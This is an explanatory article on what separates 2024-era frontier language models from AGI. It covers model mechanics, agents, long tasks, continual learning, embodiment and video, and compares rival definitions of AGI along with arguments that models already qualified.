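# What Separates Frontier Language Models from Artificial General Intelligence: Long Tasks, Continual Learning, a Body and Video

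## What a 2024 frontier model was and could do

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system with the breadth of human intellectual ability, though people disagree about the exact test. In 2024 some people said that the best language models were already AGI. Others replied that those models could not finish work lasting weeks, did not learn from use, had no body and barely handled video. The dispute continued with later models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether this model met the definition, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

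Much of the argument turns on how developers build a language model and what happens when somebody uses it, so the mechanics come first.

### Tokens, weights and training

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed list. An English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to the rule of thumb in ITPro's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model puts the firm on a collision course with OpenAI and Google*. Other languages usually need more tokens for the same text. *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI's release page for its main model of that year, gives token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages. The 17-word English version takes 24 tokens and the Gujarati version takes 33. With OpenAI's previous tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, the English took 27 and the Gujarati 145. Developers state both prices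 and size limits in tokens, so the greeting used to cost more than five times as much in Gujarati as in English.

The model itself is a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Those numbers are the weights. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and have it predict each token from the ones before it. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, they adjust the weights $\theta$ to lower

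$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. A token that the network was certain of adds nothing to the sum; one that it gave a chance of one in a thousand adds about 6.9. An algorithm nudges every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total, then repeats this on the next batch of text, for trillions of tokens. Nobody types in grammar or geography. Whatever the model has of them ended up in the weights because it helped with prediction.

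GPT stands for "generative pretrained transformer" (Belcic and Stryker, *What is GPT-4o?*). A transformer is a network design in which the computation at each token can draw on all the tokens before it.

Pretraining also leaves the model without information about events after a certain date. Google Cloud's reference page *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists April 2024 as the knowledge cutoff for Anthropic's model and 20 June 2024 as its release date. A user who asked about news from May 2024 had to supply that news.

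A freshly pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering. Give it a question and it may well produce four more questions, as if it were partway through an exam paper. Developers therefore keep training the same weights on other material. They usually start with examples of good replies. Then they ask people to compare pairs of replies to the same request, and fit a second network, the reward model, to predict the preferences. A common form is

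$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for a reply and $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score, does the rest: the model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring replies become likelier.

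The score can also come from a program instead of human preferences. The program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run code against tests. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to produce o1, the first prominent reasoning model, which it previewed in September 2024. A reasoning model is trained to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. The working consists of ordinary tokens, in which the model can try an approach, find a contradiction and start again. More working generally improved answers in mathematics and programming, but it also took longer and cost more.

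### One request, and the same conversation a day later

When training ends, developers fix the model's weights and release it. Google Cloud sold Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a version name that ended in its date, 20240620, and that version had the same weights in October as in June.

Suppose a tenant in 2024 pastes a 3,000-word lease into a chat application and asks whether she may sublet. Software splits the lease and the question into roughly 4,000 tokens and puts the developer's standing instructions in front of them. All of this goes into the context window, the text, images and other input that a model can take into account at one time. The network computes a probability for every token on its list, the software picks one of the likelier ones and adds it to the end, and the network runs again. After a couple of hundred rounds, the model produces a stop signal. The completed answer is that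 the tenant needs the landlord's written consent under clause 14.

She replies that a later amendment struck out clause 14. The next answer takes the amendment into account, although the model's weights have not changed. The software sends the lease and the question again, this time followed by the first answer and her correction, and the network computes a continuation of this longer text. This is called in-context learning.

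The next morning she reopens the conversation. The application sends the saved transcript to the model along with her new message, so the amendment still applies. The model did no work for her overnight. With o1, the software discarded the model's reasoning after each answer, so the reopened conversation held its conclusions but not the steps that had led to them.

Now suppose that she opens a new conversation instead. The model no longer has access to the lease or her correction. If she pastes in the lease again but leaves out the amendment, the model will rely on clause 14 as before, and it will do the same for her neighbour with the identical lease. Some 2024 products partly addressed this problem. ChatGPT could save short notes about a user and insert them into the context window in later conversations, without changing the model's weights. When Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Sonnet,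 it described memory only as a feature it was exploring.

Her correction could reach the weights only through a new round of training, and so only in a later version of the model. Anthropic stated in the same announcement that it did not train its generative models on what users submitted unless they gave explicit permission. OpenAI did train on consumer conversations unless the user opted out, but one tenant's remark about one lease would have been a tiny part of that material.

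When a long conversation fills the window, the software has to drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's release page for its September 2026 model, each round of summarising in a long programming session can omit why a fix failed or how a component behaves. OpenAI's remedy, still experimental at launch, was to let the model keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier ones.

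### From model to agent

The model described so far only takes in text and produces text. To let it act, developers wrap it in a harness, software that supplies tools, memory and instructions. The harness lists the available commands in the context window, such as searching the web or running a program. When the model outputs a command in the agreed format, the harness executes it and adds the result to the window, and the model continues from there. A model that repeatedly acts and reads the result before acting again is called an agent.

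Fixing a software bug is an example of the loop. The model requests a file, and the harness pastes it in. The model then proposes a change, and the harness applies it and runs the tests. If any tests fail, the error messages become the input to the next attempt. In 2024, Anthropic ran an internal evaluation of this kind, in which models had to repair or extend open-source software from a plain description of the desired change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems, while Claude 3 Opus, the company's top model three months earlier, solved 38%. Because Anthropic picked the problems, the gap between its two models is more informative than the 64% alone.

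A model's tools can include a whole computer. The harness sends a screenshot, the model outputs a mouse movement or keystrokes, and the harness sends the next screenshot. Anthropic released this capability to developers as a public beta in October 2024, with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and warned that it was error-prone. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop work, the upgraded model completed 14.9% of tasks when it worked from screenshots alone.

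The same weights can do well in one harness and badly in another. Any claim about what a 2024 model could do is therefore partly a claim about the software around it at the time.

### The main models of 2024

The table is history. It gives each model as the public or paying developers could use it during 2024.

| Model | Released | Took in | Put out | Context window, in tokens | Tools and computer use |
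|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | February (preview) | Text, images, sound, video | Text | 1 million in preview, later 2 million | Tools |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May | Text and images; speech and live video later in the year | Text; speech later in the year | 128,000 | Tools |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June | Text and images | Text | 200,000 | Tools; computer use in beta from October |
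| o1 (OpenAI) | September (preview), December (full) | Text; images from December | Text | 128,000 in preview, 200,000 in full | No tools at first; developers' own tools from December |

OpenAI designed GPT-4o to do more than the public could use at launch. Earlier versions of ChatGPT's voice mode had chained three models together. One transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. With GPT-4 this took 5.4 seconds on average. The middle model received only words, so it had no access to tone, background noise or whether more than one person was talking. OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a single network across text, images and sound, an approach called native multimodality, and reported an average response time of 320 milliseconds to spoken input. The company described a model that would accept any mixture of text, sound, images and video. On launch day the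 public could use only text and image input and text output, so people who judged GPT-4o in June 2024 were mostly judging a text-and-image model. Paying users got the new voice mode over the following months and live video in December. Image output from GPT-4o itself did not arrive until 2025.

Gemini 1.5 Pro had an unusually large context window. Google said a million tokens could hold about 700,000 words or an hour of video. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 200,000 tokens held around 150,000 words, the length of a long novel, and GPT-4o's window held rather less.

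OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024. The company published high benchmark scores and invited safety researchers to apply for early access, but did not release the model until April 2025. Claims made about o3 in late December 2024 are therefore based on results from OpenAI and a few partners rather than on ordinary use.

Critics raised four objections to all of these models. They said that a model could not complete a single connected project that might take a skilled person weeks. They pointed out that its weights stayed fixed during use, so it gained no lasting skill from experience. It had no body, so it could not sense or act on the physical world directly. It also handled video poorly or not at all, though people take in a moving scene without effort.

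The leading models of December 2026 are several generations newer than those of 2024. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as its new frontier model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, dates to 17 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, alongside Claude Mythos 5.2, a version with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, describes the model of that name, released on 28 October, as Google's strongest. The cheaper Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November, with a million-token window and a price of $3 per million input tokens, according to Levytam (2026) in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same input price and a window one-fifth the size. Anthropic reports on its product page, *Claude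 Fable 5.2*, that the model can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, each working on part of the job. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six current models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the standard that Epoch sets for its own employees.

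## What counts as artificial general intelligence

Whether a model falls short of AGI because it has no body depends on how one defines AGI, and researchers were defining it in incompatible ways long before today's chatbots.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about the arms race that nanotechnology might set off. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean a system that is at least as complex and as fast as a human brain, can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and can serve almost anywhere in industry or war where people would otherwise need a human mind. The examples included running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. Such a system did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as it could replace one.

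Around 2002, two AI researchers, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative, so Goertzel asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The name drew a contrast with narrow AI, such as a chess program, and avoided "strong AI", which philosophers already used for a claim about whether machines have minds. Gubrud had used the term in an earlier article, but hardly anybody noticed the article, and Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he learned of it only some years later.

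Legg and Goertzel applied the term AGI to a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues (2023) point out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Many people now use the term for a superhuman or even a conscious machine, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

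### Four properties that get confused

Much of the confusion comes from treating four properties as one. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do. Level of skill is how well it does them. A pocket calculator, in Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Ability to learn is how readily a system gets good at something its makers did not prepare it for. Independence is how much it does without a person steering it, so even a thermostat is highly independent.

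A 2024 model had a broader range of abilities than any one person. It could, for example, explain a point of tax law in Portuguese and then debug a program. Its skill ranged from excellent to poor. It could learn within a conversation but didn't retain what it learned afterwards, and it needed someone to guide it through long tasks. People who defined general intelligence by different properties could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the model had it.

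### Definitions of intelligence itself

One approach is to define intelligence in anything at all, whether a person, a rat or a chess program, and worry about the human level later. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, take it to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn the phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

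Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history so far. $\mu$ is an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. The rewards represent the goal, so it doesn't need to be described in words. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum runs over $E$, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1.

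$K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth. $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the weighted total.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores poorly on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It plays chess extremely well, but chess carries little weight in the measure because it is a fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue is useless at everything else. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations would score higher.

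The formula also accounts for long tasks. Legg and Hutter considered shrinking future rewards by a fixed factor at each step, as is standard in reinforcement learning. With a factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. They rejected the idea because, however far ahead an agent plans, some task requires planning further. Learning matters even more, since the agent has to discover from the rewards what to do. The formula puts no limits on an agent's internal workings, so how it learns makes no difference. Anything a language model with fixed weights learns within its context window therefore counts fully, and the model's score would suffer only once the history outgrew the window.

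Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to approximate it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and conceded that building a practical test was not straightforward. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification but welcomes the rest of the idea. A more immediate problem for the argument about AGI is that the formula gives a score but no threshold for AGI. Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would fall on the scale, and wondered whether it might be not that high compared with some learning algorithms.

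François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to any standard that rewards skill alone, because developers can buy skill. Suppose that a program stores an enormous number of situations from a video game, each with the right move attached, and plays by looking up the nearest match. With enough data it can play superbly, and it will be helpless in a different game. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. Slightly simplified in notation, the formula is

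$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

$T$ is a task, and the scope is the set of tasks one cares about. $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value one places on solving it. $C$ is a curriculum, a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. The most important part is the fraction at the end, where $GD$, the generalisation difficulty, is large when the solution differs a lot from anything that would have been good enough in training. $P$ stands for priors, the part of the solution the system had from the start, and $E$ for experience, the relevant new information it received during training. If two systems reach the same skill at equally difficult tasks and one of them needed twice as much information in total,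 it scores half as much.

Chollet calls the procedure that trains a neural network the "intelligent system" and the resulting frozen network only a "skill program". On a literal reading, the intelligence behind GPT-4o belonged to OpenAI's training process, and GPT-4o was a product of that process. One can also treat the released model as the learner and the examples in its context window as its training. The question is then how few examples it needs to master something new. Chollet does not require the learning to last. His formula resets the system before each new task, and he mentions lifelong learning only as a possible extension.

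Chollet also built ARC, a benchmark to accompany the definition. It consists of grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)* fairly objects that such a test may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle.

### Definitions by human performance

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". "Highly autonomous" requires independence, so a capable system that needed new instructions every hour would not qualify. "Outperform" requires better than human performance, but the charter doesn't specify which humans. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages.

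Paid work includes physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI had robots in mind, since the company closed its robotics research in 2021. That is weak evidence about what the 2018 charter meant, and the charter makes no exception for physical work. A system without a body could still qualify if desk work made up more than half of all paid work, which depends on how work is counted. Morris and colleagues also object that some abilities people associate with intelligence have no clear price, and that the law might stop a company from using a capable system. OpenAI has not kept to the charter's wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work or autonomy.

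Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, proposed a definition of AGI that is easier to check. It covers any intelligence that is flexible and general, and at least comparable to a human's in resourcefulness and reliability. In 2022 he attached five tasks: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an arbitrary kitchen, write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. A single system should manage at least three of them, according to the list of definitions in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). A system could therefore pass without cooking, which needs a body, or understanding a film, which normally involves video.

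Morris and colleagues use a scale with several levels rather than a single threshold, and grade systems on two axes, performance and generality. The lowest performance grade for an AI system, Emerging, means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. For the higher grades, they compare the system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing leaves out people who are not fluent and literate. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of those adults, an Expert one the 90th and a Virtuoso one the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone.

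Generality has two values, narrow and general. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was superhuman and narrow. ChatGPT in September 2023 was general and Emerging, although it wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level. A general system earns a grade by reaching that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't specify the proportion, but they expect it to be very high and probably short of 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too.

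"Levels of AGI" treats the ability to do physical tasks as making a system more general, but not as a prerequisite for AGI. It does require the ability to learn new skills, on the reasoning that nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use, but it does not specify how long the learning must last. It classifies ChatGPT as general even though the model's weights stayed fixed during use, so learning within a conversation was presumably enough for the lowest level of AGI.

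A separate scale measures independence, from no AI at all, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people still choose which level to use. A hospital could have an AGI by this definition and use it only to answer questions. Under OpenAI's charter, a system that could only answer questions would not be AGI.

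Others have since tried to refine the scheme. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing and proposed five levels of generality instead. Google DeepMind then published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which sets out the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

### The definitions against the four gaps

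In the table, "required" means that a system without the ability cannot meet the definition or, where the definition is a scale, cannot score well. "Helpful" means that the ability would count in the system's favour, and "irrelevant" means that it would not count by itself. Several marks are interpretations of loosely worded definitions, and another reader might reasonably rate them one step higher or lower.

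| Definition | Long tasks | Learning after deployment | A body | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Required: must serve in "essentially any phase" of industrial or military operations | Helpful: must "acquire" knowledge, but when is left open | Required, as control of machines: flying an aeroplane is one of the examples | Helpful: not mentioned, though useful to a pilot |
| Legg and Hutter | Helpful: planning has no cut-off, but each task only adds to a sum | Required: the agent must discover its goal from rewards | Irrelevant: any sensors or actuators will do | Irrelevant: observations are symbols of any kind |
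| Chollet | Helpful: length is not in the formula, but long tasks can be in the scope | Required: intelligence "must involve learning and adaptation", though it need not carry over between tasks | Irrelevant: bodily reflexes are "too specific to be of interest" | Irrelevant: inputs are strings of bits from any source |
| OpenAI's charter | Required: "highly autonomous" rules out constant steering | Helpful: the test is performance, however the system came by it | Helpful: physical work counts, but only "most" work is needed | Helpful: some paid work depends on it |
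| Marcus's five tasks | Helpful: the 10,000-line program is one task of five | Helpful: "flexible" suggests it, but no task tests it directly | Helpful: the kitchen is one task of five | Helpful: the film is one task of five |
| Morris and colleagues | Helpful: tasks should be ones that people value, with no set length | Required: learning new skills is a prerequisite, with no word on how long they must last | Helpful: adds generality, "not a prerequisite" in substance | Helpful: a cognitive ability among many |

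No row requires video, and only the oldest requires a body, which could be a machine operated by remote control. Critics who say that a model is not AGI because it cannot learn have much better support, though none of these texts requires the learning to be permanent. The argument from long tasks rests mainly on the charter's two words about autonomy. It also has some support from Morris and colleagues, who write that a system can be denied a given level if there are tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. That is hard to reconcile with their rule about most tasks, so whether failing a single month-long project counts against a model could depend on which passage a critic cites.

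### One model, six verdicts

The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic sold in late 2024 could operate a computer but failed most of the desktop tasks in OSWorld.

Gubrud's definition excludes the model because it could neither run a mine nor fly an aeroplane. OpenAI's charter also excludes it, because a system that finishes about one desktop task in seven is not highly autonomous and seems unlikely to outperform people at most paid work. On Marcus's list, the model could not do the kitchen task without a body or the film task without video input. To qualify, it would have needed to do all three remaining tasks, and nobody had shown it reliably writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

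Legg and Hutter's formula gives the model a score, presumably well above Deep Blue's, but nobody can calculate it, and the formula sets no threshold for general intelligence. Under Chollet's definition, the frozen model is a skill program and gets no score of its own. If it is treated as a learner that works from its context window, it gets some credit for picking up new tasks, minus whatever it already knew about them from training.

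Only Morris and colleagues' scale comes close to counting frontier language models as AGI. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), it places the AI systems of around 2024 at "Emerging AGI". But Morris and colleagues write that "Competent AGI" best fits many earlier ideas of AGI, and that no public system had reached that grade when they wrote. An enthusiast and a sceptic could therefore both cite the scale accurately while agreeing on the facts about Claude.

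### Whether the term is too loose to use

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and former chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that human intelligence is itself specialised, so "general" is the wrong word for it and for any machine we build to match it.

Chollet accepts the premise and supplies much of the evidence for it. People cannot multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, and they cope well with shapes in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. They can find a nearly shortest route through a few dots by eye, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining dot. These examples are enough to support the premise without the No Free Lunch theorem, under which any two optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem is weaker support than it seems, because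 the problems that come up in our universe are not an even sample of all possible ones.

The idea of general intelligence can still be useful. Chollet compares it with physical fitness. A human body could not survive in most of the universe, but some people are fitter than others, and a fit person tends to do well at many different sports. "General" can work in the same way if it means about as broad as human ability, over the tasks that matter to humans. Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term, also accepts that no real intelligence is totally general but maintains that some are more general than others. That seems a sufficient answer to LeCun if AGI means ability about as broad as a human's. It is less help to Legg and Hutter, who wanted a measure that did not depend on humans, and Chollet explicitly disagrees with them about this.

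The loose everyday use of the term is a separate and worse problem. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Morris and colleagues' remedy is to place rival definitions at different levels on one scale. They put the view that the language models of 2023 were already AGI at Emerging, Legg's original idea at Competent, and OpenAI's charter at Virtuoso. Two people who disagree only about where to draw the line can then quickly see that this is their only disagreement. The scale cannot accommodate Chollet's definition, because a percentile measures how well a system performs and not how much data it needed to reach that level. A model could reach the 99th percentile in most professions and still be a very inefficient learner.

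## The case that a 2024 model was already general intelligence

People who called the models of 2023 and 2024 AGI knew that those models invented court cases and got sums wrong. They thought such faults were beside the point, since people are unreliable too. Their argument has three premises:

1. General intelligence means competence across a broad range of tasks. It doesn't mean perfection.
2. The leading models were competent across an open-ended range of tasks, including some that nobody had trained them for.
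3. Nothing that the models lacked is necessary for general intelligence.

Premise 3 is not fully independent of premise 1. Anyone who thinks a body or a lasting memory is necessary must deny that broad competence is enough, which means rejecting premise 1. It still helps to state premise 3 separately, because much of the dispute has been about particular missing abilities.

### Who made the argument

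The best-known early version of this argument, by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, and Peter Norvig, formerly Google's director of research, appeared in the magazine *Noema* in October 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared ChatGPT and its rivals with ENIAC, the American computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it could run instructions in sequence, repeat them in loops and choose between them, so people could program it for many kinds of calculation that earlier machines could not do. Historians still count it as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though later ones were much better. Norvig made the same point on LinkedIn, writing that AGI "is not solved, but it has arrived", as powered flight arrived at Kitty Hawk in 1903. Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig* reproduces the remark.

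Agüera y Arcas and Norvig listed five ways in which the models were general: topics, tasks, languages, kinds of input and output, and "instructability". Most of the argument rests on instructability, by which they meant in-context learning. Earlier AI systems did the jobs that engineers had prepared them for. A user of ChatGPT could make up a job on the spot, for instance by defining "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and asking for some. (North and south would do.)

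Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also gave four reasons why so few people agreed with them. Some people doubted the tests. Some were committed to a rival theory of AI, such as the view that intelligence requires explicit symbols and logic. Others wanted to keep something special for humans or for living things, or worried about the economic consequences. Only doubt about the tests is a reason to think the claim is false, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig partly shared it. They accepted that developers often tuned models narrowly to exam questions, so a model could pass a bar or medical exam without being fit to practise. They replied to people with rival theories that how a system is built shouldn't matter if it passes a good test, and that if passing isn't enough, somebody should improve the test.

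A few days after the full release of o1 in December 2024, Vahid Kazemi, who worked at OpenAI, posted that "we have already achieved AGI and it's even more clear with O1", as quoted in *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024). Kazemi granted that the models were not better than every human at every task, but said they were "better than most humans at most tasks". Kazemi also responded to the complaint that language models only follow recipes, arguing that the scientific method is a recipe too, consisting of observing, hypothesising and verifying.

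Al-Sibai, a journalist at Futurism, expected critics to find this definition convenient. Its main weakness is that it compares models with "most humans". Most people can't write a line of Python or a sentence of Portuguese, so a model can beat most of them at either without being very good at it. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Kazemi's claim is plausible for o1 on written questions if the comparison is with most humans, but much harder to defend if it is with skilled adults.

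*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks published in *Nature* in February 2026, is the most developed version of this case. They use a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They rank the evidence in three tiers, which Johnson summarises for the University of California. The lowest tier is ordinary literacy and conversation. The middle tier is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at an academic olympiad or solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which Chen and colleagues don't require because hardly any human manages it. They judged that current models had reached the lower two tiers.

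That judgement was about the models of early 2026. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. Language models first reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad in summer 2025. The comment therefore supports the case for a 2024 model less than its headline conclusion suggests.

Much of the comment answers objections. The replies below are paraphrased from passages that readers quote and discuss under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers.

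| Objection | Answer from Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Models state falsehoods with confidence | They do so less than they did, and people have false memories and biases |
| Models have no inner model of the world | It is enough to predict what would happen if circumstances were different |
| Models need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year |
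| Models have no goals of their own | An oracle that speaks only when somebody asks it a question can still be intelligent |
| Models have no body | People would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio |

### Breadth of knowledge and breadth of ability

The range of subjects a model can discuss is weak support for premise 1's idea of generality, because an encyclopedia covers more subjects than any person and can't do anything. The argument has to rest on the range of things the model can do.

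A wide range of uses may not be enough to make a system generally intelligent. *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis in reply to the *Noema* essay, points out that graphics chips were first used for video games and now train neural networks. The World Wide Web began as a way to share scientific papers and now hosts shops. Nobody calls either generally intelligent. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because engineers had to work for years to make the web suitable for shopping, while the user of a language model only describes the new task and the model adapts.

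The ENIAC comparison has a different problem. Computing has an exact definition of a universal machine, which can carry out any procedure that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, but intelligence has no accepted equivalent. In a comment on Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing, who worked out the idea for computation, would have applied it to intelligence. People can check whether a computer is general by looking at its instructions, but they have to judge whether ChatGPT is general from samples of its behaviour, and they can disagree about what those samples show.

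Another objection concerns how a system gets its answers. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argues in the same discussion that a big enough look-up table could in principle store a good reply to anything a person might type. It would pass every written test, but nobody would think it intelligent. Chen and colleagues argue that we judge other people by their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. Maudlin replies that we already know other people have brains like ours and learned roughly as we did, so their good answers are better evidence of intelligence than the same answers from a machine.

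Maudlin seems right that behaviour can't be the definition of intelligence. It doesn't follow that a language model resembles the table. With a list of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token messages is

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Most of those messages are gibberish, but even the sensible ones far outnumber anything that a model's weights could store one by one. Whatever a model does with a question nobody has asked before, it isn't retrieving a finished reply. Maudlin thinks the size of the table is irrelevant, because once one unintelligent system can produce good answers, a smaller one might too. The example offered of a smaller one is the language model itself, and whether that is unintelligent is the point in dispute.

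*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the disagreement to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism will not accept premise 1 however well a model performs.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, also object to judging by behaviour alone, but some of their evidence is behavioural. They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still answered confidently. That is a real defect, and a test that scored confidence as well as accuracy would catch it without looking inside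 the model. The paper also cites Legg and Hutter's definition as part of the original standard for AGI, but that definition measures only how much reward an agent collects, so it doesn't support the objection to judging by behaviour.

Premise 1 holds only in a narrower form. Competence has to include coping with unfamiliar tasks, and someone has to specify how good is good enough. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related criticism of the *Nature* comment, that it shifts from "general intelligence" to the label "AGI". A reader could accept that the models had some general intelligence in the everyday sense without accepting that they met any particular standard for AGI.

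### New tasks and familiar test questions

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that the models of 2023 were competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, provided that people could express the task and the answer in ordinary language and measure performance. These conditions exclude physical work such as plumbing, and they are hard to apply to a month-long project with no agreed answer.

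Within the conditions, there was good evidence that a 2024 model could adapt to an unfamiliar task. In February 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book and other material on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. Google reported that the model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. The model had not memorised the language, so it must have used the material it was given.

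Models also failed at tasks that looked absurdly easy by comparison. Marcus and Davis noted in 2023 that models could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, though their training text presumably explained both. Multiplication is hard for a model that answers at once because it must produce the leading digits of the product first, and those depend on carries from the digits further right. In 2024 GPT-4o often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because it receives tokens, not letters. A harness that let the model run a short program fixed both the multiplication and the counting errors. Whether premise 2 still holds depends on whether the model is judged alone or with its tools.

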